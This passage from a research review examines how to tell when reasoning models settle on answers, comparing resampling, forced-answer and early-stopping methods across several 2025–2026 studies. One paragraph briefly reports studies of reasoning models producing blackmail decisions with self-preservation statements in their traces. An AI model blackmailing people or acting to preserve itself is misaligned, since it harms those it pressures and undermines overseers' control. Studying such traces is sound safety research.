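This matters for Li and colleagues' donor corruption test, which replaced a step with text from another problem and barely changed accuracy. The model may have ignored the inserted text and recovered from the gap. Li and colleagues made the same replacement in nearby steps, so the difference between the two kinds of step is still informative. But the test could underestimate how much the original steps of both kinds mattered.

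Deleting a sentence has a similar weakness. The model may write the same idea again later, so a single deletion can make an important step look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They did this for 20 blackmail traces from each of four reasoning models, with 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the final decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects.

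### Right answers survive regeneration more often

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) used a method that takes less compute and tested many more traces. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, generated one new ending, and checked whether the original answer came back. They tested five reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, right answers came back more often on average than wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, right answers came back 95.5% of the time and wrong ones 61.7%.

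For gpt-oss-20b, they also tried earlier cuts. The table shows how often the original answer came back.

| Benchmark | Original answer | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Right | 73.0% | 78.6% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Wrong | 17.1% | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| HMMT February 2026 | Right | 60.2% | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| HMMT February 2026 | Wrong | 12.3% | 18.1% | 29.7% |
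| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Right | 45.0% | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | Wrong | 5.9% | 8.6% | 14.0% |

On AIME 2025, wrong answers came back 42.6% of the time on average, so at most 47% of the wrong traces (0.426 ÷ 0.9) can have had a 90% or higher chance of repeating their answer. At least half of them therefore had not settled on their answer with a quarter of the text still to come. By the same calculation, at least 84% of wrong traces and 38% of right ones on the science problems had not settled by that point.

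Sampling one new ending per trace can't show which traces had settled on an answer. An average of 42.6% could mean that every wrong trace had roughly that chance of repeating its answer, or that 42.6% of them were certain to repeat it and the rest would never repeat it.

Right answers may also recur more often than wrong ones because the model gives them more often overall, so the gap alone doesn't show when an answer is determined. If a model solves a problem in 70% of complete samples, resampling would produce the right answer 70% of the time even if the prefix had no influence. Wrong answers are often split among several alternatives, so each would recur less often. The increase in recurrence from one cut to the next is better evidence of the trace's influence. On AIME 2025, moving the cut from 25% to 75% of the trace raised the recurrence rate by 15 points for right answers and 25 points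 for wrong ones.

The averages cover only problems on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, so they leave out problems it always solved, where early settling is most likely. Iwase and colleagues describe the gap as a useful signal from the model's behaviour and do not claim to explain its cause.

Their data also allow a check on the method. The average of $q_t$ over sampled traces should equal $q_0$, so new endings should be right as often as the original ones. The two rates were within a few points of each other in most combinations, but for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 90% with the original endings to 77% with the new ones. Cutting and restarting the trace seems to have changed that model's behaviour, so its results are less reliable evidence about uninterrupted runs.

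### The cost in tokens

Resampling is expensive because every cut needs its own continuations. If a trace has $L$ tokens and the cuts are evenly spaced, an average continuation has about $L/2$ tokens, and $c$ cuts with $m$ continuations each cost about

$$c \times m \times \frac{L}{2}$$

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes about 30 million tokens per trace, or 600 million for all 20 traces. Bigelow and colleagues studied much shorter traces, but testing alternatives at every token still took about a million tokens per text, or about $2 at GPT-3.5's prices.

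Sampling 20 continuations from each of ten cuts in a 4,208-token trace would generate about 420,000 tokens, or 100 times the length of the trace. Doing this for 60 problems, with one greedy and five sampled traces each, would generate about 150 million tokens.

A researcher who needs only averages can use much less compute. Generating one new ending from the 75% mark should add about 25% to the compute needed for a trace. Iwase and colleagues measured 25% to 34% for four of their models and 49% to 60% for the fifth. In a study of how Qwen3-8B judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, drew one continuation from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces to estimate the average effects of those sentences. This method covers many traces but cannot locate the settling point of any one of them.

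A researcher can find settling points with moderate compute by starting with widely spaced cuts and adding more where the answer distribution changes most. Repeatedly halving the interval would need about eight cuts for 144 sentences, but this is reliable only if an answer's share never falls after it has risen. The binary-digits trace moved away from the correct answer for several sentences before turning back towards it, and a search with few cuts could miss such a reversal.

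## Repeated forced answers within one trace

A forced answer takes a few dozen tokens at most, while a resampled continuation can take thousands. Researchers can therefore force answers at many points in one trace and look for the point after which the answer stops changing. In several studies, that point comes around the middle of the trace. This suggests early commitment, but repetition alone is weak evidence for it, because a forced answer can repeat for a long stretch and then change.

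### Finding the last change

Lanham and colleagues (2023) started this line of work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they cut chains of thought short or corrupted them and found that this could lower accuracy. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, adapted the idea to reasoning models. After each sentence they insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add the opening words of an answer, and record what the model gives. If $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_i$ the answer after sentence $i$, the last switch is

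$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

with $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes.

Suppose a trace has ten sentences and the forced answers, starting with $A_0$, are 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7. The answer last changes at sentence 6, so 40% of the trace comes after the model has settled. Counting from sentence 3, where the answer first matches the final one, gives 70%. Datta and colleagues treat changes like the 3 at sentence 5 as noise, using a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only once it has held for a set number of sentences. If that number is two, the rule accepts 7 at sentence 4 and ignores the return to 3, which gives 60%. These choices explain part of the spread in published results.

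### The case for early settling

Datta and colleagues sampled traces at temperature 0.6 from four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b. On multiple-choice and numerical questions they recorded the most probable answer at each cut, so sampling affected those forced answers only through the text of the trace. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Its results vary widely between tasks.

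| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 42.6% | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 41.3% | 56.6% |

If the answer never changed, the model could already give it before writing any reasoning. This happened nearly always when the task was choosing a tool, but in only about one in five numerical problems. Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14.6 points on multiple choice and 60.3 points on numerical problems. The 32% figure therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than it reflects when a model settles on an answer it has to work out.

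The token shares must have been calculated without traces whose answer never changed, because otherwise the share for choosing a tool would be close to 99%. The figure for that task is therefore based on about 12 of 1,000 traces, yet it appears to make up a quarter of the 760-token average.

Smoothing matters most on hard mathematics. On AIME 2026 problems, it raised the share of tokens after the last change in the forced answer from 16.4% to 32.9%. The sample may be tiny, because the reported accuracy of 72.7% matches 8 correct answers out of 11. Smoothing removes brief flips that probably mean little, but it can also hide a real change at the end. If an answer must hold for three sentences to count and the model reaches the correct answer only in its last sentence, the smoothed record ends on the old answer, and the trace seems to have settled much earlier than it did.

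Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that 41% to 52% of tokens come after a model first reaches its final answer. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science benchmarks, sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with three random seeds. They count from the first match, which is sentence 3 in the example, so the range is an upper limit on the share of text written after the model settles on its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, an early guess can easily match the final answer by chance.

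Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, stopped the model when successive forced answers agreed and reported little loss of accuracy. Min and colleagues got a very different result when they tried the same kind of rule on their own benchmarks at the settings above.

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped on agreement | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
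| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 35.1% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.3% | 21.9% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 23.2% | 90.9% |

The rule stopped these models after less than a fifth of their usual output. If agreement at that point had meant that the models had settled on an answer, stopping there would have barely changed their accuracy.

### When agreement first appears

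The most detailed evidence against treating agreement between forced answers as a sign that the trace has settled comes from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026). They generated each trace once and froze it, then forced answers from copies of the partial text every 64 tokens. The forced answers never fed back into the trace, so they tested every stopping rule on the same reasoning. For their main analysis, they sampled three traces from the 7B distilled R1 model for each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

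They looked for the first point at which three forced answers in a row agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". They found one in 1,477 of the 1,500 traces. The answer at that point was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% at the end of the trace. In 736 traces the model gave the same answer three times in a row and later changed it, and 84.2% of those traces ended with the correct answer.

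In one of these traces, the correct answer was −24/25. The model gave 0 at the first cut and repeated it 27 times, through token 1,728 of 3,683, before eventually reaching the right answer. In another trace, the model had to say what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two thirds of the trace, the forced answer was the letter D, although the question had no lettered options.

Mo and colleagues see these repeated answers as placeholders that the model outputs when forced to answer before its reasoning has produced one. They tested this by forcing answers from the same partial traces with two differently worded prompts, using two models on three mathematics benchmarks. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither prompt was noticeably more accurate, so the early disagreement does not come from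 one bad prompt.

The comparison lacks a useful baseline for how often the same wording gives two different answers at the same point. If the researchers sampled the forced answers, that rate would not be zero. But randomness in a short answer would show that the model had no firm answer yet, so the conclusion about early cuts would still hold.

Two annotators also read all 134 cases from one run in which the forced answers agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in 24.6% of cases and had not yet reached any answer in 56.7%. In the other 18.7%, the answers agreed only because of their format, as with the letter D. This run had a limit of 3,072 tokens and counted short spells of agreement, and Mo and colleagues note that such conditions make unfinished reasoning more common. The share of cases in which the model had settled on the wrong value is therefore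 probably higher than 24.6% for longer spells.

Agreement at the end of a trace is a better sign of correctness, but not as good as it first appears. In 186 traces every forced answer was the same throughout, and 97.8% of these were correct. In 1,205 traces the last five forced answers agreed, and 90.4% were correct. That is no better than the 90.7% accuracy across all traces, although Mo and colleagues take both figures as evidence that late agreement goes with correctness. The 186 traces are only 12% of the total, so on MATH-500 this model could seldom give its final answer from the start.

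### Waiting for longer agreement

A natural response is to require more consecutive answers to agree. Mo and colleagues tried this on 3,420 traces from the two models, forcing an answer every 128 tokens and stopping once a set number in a row agreed.

| Forced answers that had to agree | Traces stopped | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,167 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
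| 3 | 3,037 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 2,888 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 2,045 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 887 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 611 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Stopping after twelve agreeing answers was premature in 216 cases. In 155 of them the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer, in 45 it would have replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16 it would have dropped a right one. Some imbalance between lost corrections and avoided errors is unavoidable because most of these traces end correctly, but the 155 corrections were still lost.

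The table is weak evidence for Mo and colleagues' conclusion that the share of premature stops levels off near 7%. The last two figures have 95% margins of about 2 points each, so the true share could still be falling. Each row also covers a different set of traces. Thirty agreeing answers at intervals of 128 tokens span about 3,700 tokens, so only long traces qualify, and those tend to come from harder problems on which the model changes its answer more often.

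In the same table, an answer that stayed the same across twelve forced answers, or about 1,400 tokens, was the final one 89% of the time. An 11% error rate is too high for stopping a model automatically, but it is tolerable for using finished traces to estimate when models tend to settle, as long as the researcher reports it.

### 3,520 stopping rules

Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 rules across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed to check that they had not just picked bad settings. The rules varied the number of recent answers considered (from 1 to 30), the share that had to agree (60%, 80% or all), how often to force an answer, how many tokens the model had to write first, and which answers to ignore. Before looking at the results, they fixed three standards, which they call gates.

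| Gate | Largest allowed loss of accuracy | Smallest allowed saving in tokens | Combinations in which the rule must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

No rule passed any gate on the development set, the problems reserved for choosing a rule. Forty rules stayed within the 1-point limit, but they saved at most 0.2% of tokens. The smallest loss was 2.7 points among rules that saved 10% and 11.8 points among those that saved 30%. Mo and colleagues also reproduced CertaIndex, a published method that stops once three answers agree without hedging, and it lost 56 to 70 points.

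The count of zero is fragile. The 18 combinations have equal weight, and the AIME 2024 ones have only six development problems each, so one lost AIME answer lowers the average by 0.93 points, nearly the whole conservative allowance. If every problem is weighted equally instead, 634 rules stay within the 1-point limit, and the best saves 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test problems.

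A firmer result is the comparison with a method that does not use agreement. DEER, from Yang and colleagues' *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), forces a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model is confident enough in it. For a trial answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the confidence is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$C = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i)\Big)$$

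DEER passed all three gates. At the conservative setting, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2% of tokens. It also passed on the test problems and on two models that were not used in the design. On the training and development problems together, DEER lost 0.5 points when saving 28% of tokens, while the agreement rule with the smallest loss lost 6.0 points for the same saving.

DEER differs from the agreement rules in both where it checks and what it measures, so Mo and colleagues swapped these one at a time. Measuring agreement at DEER's breaks still lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when it saved 10% of tokens. Measuring confidence at the regular intervals raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the same saving. The difference in accuracy therefore comes from what the method measures.

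A likely reason is that a greedily decoded forced answer doesn't show how probable that answer was. If the model gave 0 a probability of 30% and spread the rest thinly over many other values, greedy decoding would return 0 every time. Twenty-seven repetitions of 0 would then look like certainty, even though the confidence score stayed at 0.3.

### Is confidence reliable?

Min and colleagues report results that seem to contradict DEER's success. When they applied a confidence threshold of 0.95 at every step of their traces, the first answer to pass it was wrong 44% of the time. Three matching answers in a row were wrong 64% of the time. The full trace later reached the right answer in about 42% of the errors that passed the confidence threshold and 55% of the errors that were repeated three times.

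Much of the conflict comes from the threshold. In Mo and colleagues' tests, DEER passed the gates only with thresholds between about 0.97 and 0.995. At 0.95 it lost 5.9 points and would have failed all three. Min and colleagues also checked confidence at every step, which makes it more likely that a misleadingly high value will end the trace. Mo and colleagues' swap supports this explanation. At a 20% saving, stopping on confidence lost 3.1 points when confidence was checked at regular intervals and none when it was checked at DEER's less frequent breaks.

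Exiting early on a wrong answer also doesn't lower accuracy if the full trace would have been wrong too, and full traces were often wrong on Min and colleagues' harder benchmarks. When they ran DEER itself, its accuracy was within half a point of the full traces' accuracy on two of the three models in the table above. On the third, Nemotron, DEER lost 3.1 points and used 31% more tokens than the full traces, because the trial answers added more text than early stopping removed.

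Agreement can still be useful when combined with other signals. Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, waits until a small trained model classifies the latest step as repeating earlier ones. It then requires two matching trial answers and a confidence above 0.98. Across five models, it used 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy. On the 7B distilled model, accuracy fell by 2.9 points without the agreement check, 6.5 without the confidence check, and 4.1 without the repetition check.

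### Answers after the first step

*The Last Word Often Wins* forced its two Qwen2.5 models to answer after each step of their own reasoning on 200 problems, and found evidence that they did not fix their answers early. The study used greedy decoding for its primary evaluations. After the first step, the 3B model could answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1%. The upper limits of the 95% intervals are 9% and 10%, respectively.

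| Steps of reasoning before the forced answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

These models answer in a handful of steps, each of which does part of the arithmetic, so little of their text could be repetition. The result therefore doesn't transfer to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens. The 7B model also scored below the 3B model even with its whole chain, which suggests that the test missed some correct answers. Still, the slow climb shows that not all language models commit to an answer early, and that greedy decoding doesn't by itself make them do so.

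### Looking back and looking ahead

The studies of reasoning models all sampled their traces at temperature 0.6, so greedy decoding cannot explain why their results differ. The results differ largely because the studies measure different points.

| Study | Decoding of traces | Point measured |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Temperature 0.6 | Last change in the forced answer, with and without smoothing |
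| Min and colleagues | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | First match with the final answer |
| Mo and colleagues | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | First run of agreeing answers |
| *The Last Word Often Wins* | Greedy | Correct answer available after the first step |

The last change and the first match can be identified only after the trace ends, whereas a run of agreement is visible while the model is still writing. Suppose twenty evenly spaced forced answers are five 0s, then three 5s, then twelve 8s. The answer stayed the same for the last 60% of the trace, but stopping after three consecutive matching answers would have given 0. Requiring five would also have given 0, and requiring six would have given 8, but only after the fourteenth answer. A trace can therefore settle early and still contain misleading agreement before it settles.

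Looking back also guarantees that some stretch at the end will look settled, since every series of answers has a last change. The length of that stretch needs a baseline. If the answer changes $c$ times at random points in a trace, the expected share of text after the last change is

$$\frac{1}{c+1}$$

If the forced answer changes once, at a random point, half the trace follows that change on average. If it changes twice, a third follows the last change. In Datta and colleagues' smoothed data, traces whose answer changed at least once averaged 1.85 changes on multiple-choice questions and 2.14 on numerical ones. With random timing, 35% to 50% of the text would follow the last change on multiple-choice questions and 32% to 50% on numerical ones, depending on how the changes are spread across traces. The observed shares were 43%, which is within the random range, and 52%, which is barely above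 it. Finding that half the text follows the last change is therefore not enough to show that models settle unusually early.

Detecting the settled stretch as it happens is harder than measuring it afterwards. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to recognize steps after the last change in the forced answer. Their unsmoothed figures imply that, with hindsight, one could remove roughly 54% of the text on numerical problems without altering any forced answer, assuming that traces with and without changes were about equally long. Using the probe to remove 41% of the text lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and removing 52% lowered it by 9 points. Hidden states thus carry much, but not all, of the information needed to detect settling.

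### When agreement is evidence of settling

These results suggest four conditions for treating a run of identical forced answers as a sign that the model has settled.

A forced answer should count only if it stays the same when the researcher asks for it in different words, because a placeholder depends on the wording and an answer the model has worked out should not. Mo and colleagues propose requiring the same answer under two wordings, but they did not test this. Two unrelated guesses on a four-option question match a quarter of the time, so the researcher needs more wordings or a correction for chance there. Answers of the wrong type, such as a letter where the question asks for a number, should not count.

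The forced answer should also persist to the end of the trace. This means using the last change instead of the first match, reporting the result with and without smoothing, and setting aside traces in which the answer never changed from $A_0$, because they have no settling point. Persistence can be checked only on finished traces, which is fine for interpretability research but means it can't be used to stop a model early.

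An internal readout should favor the same answer as the forced one at the same point in the trace. DEER's confidence score is a simple version of such a readout, and its success is the best available evidence that requiring this agreement helps. However, the score comes from the same interruption as the forced answer, so an odd prompt can distort both. A readout that predicts the trace's own final answer from the hidden states of the uninterrupted trace avoids this problem.

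The last condition is that the pattern recurs across sampled traces of the same problem. The model should settle at a similar stage in most samples, and by then both forced answers and internal readouts should differ between traces that end in different answers. A greedy study cannot meet this condition because it has only one trace per problem. Mo and colleagues have three sampled traces for each problem but report pooled results, so it is still unknown whether settling points recur.

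The model may have settled on an answer even if one condition fails. An unusual wording may have failed to bring the answer out, or the model may have settled at very different stages in different runs. Even if all four conditions hold, the later text may still have had an influence, since the model might have changed its answer without it.

Testing the conditions takes little computation compared with resampling, which can generate 100 times as much text as the trace. A trace of 4,208 tokens, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' study, has about 66 cuts at intervals of 64 tokens. With two wordings and at most 32 tokens per answer, the forced answers at most double the text. The computation stays low only if the software stores the model's computations for the earlier text. Otherwise, it has to process the whole partial trace again for every forced answer. In Mo and colleagues' tests, this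 reprocessing would have covered 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the original traces contained.
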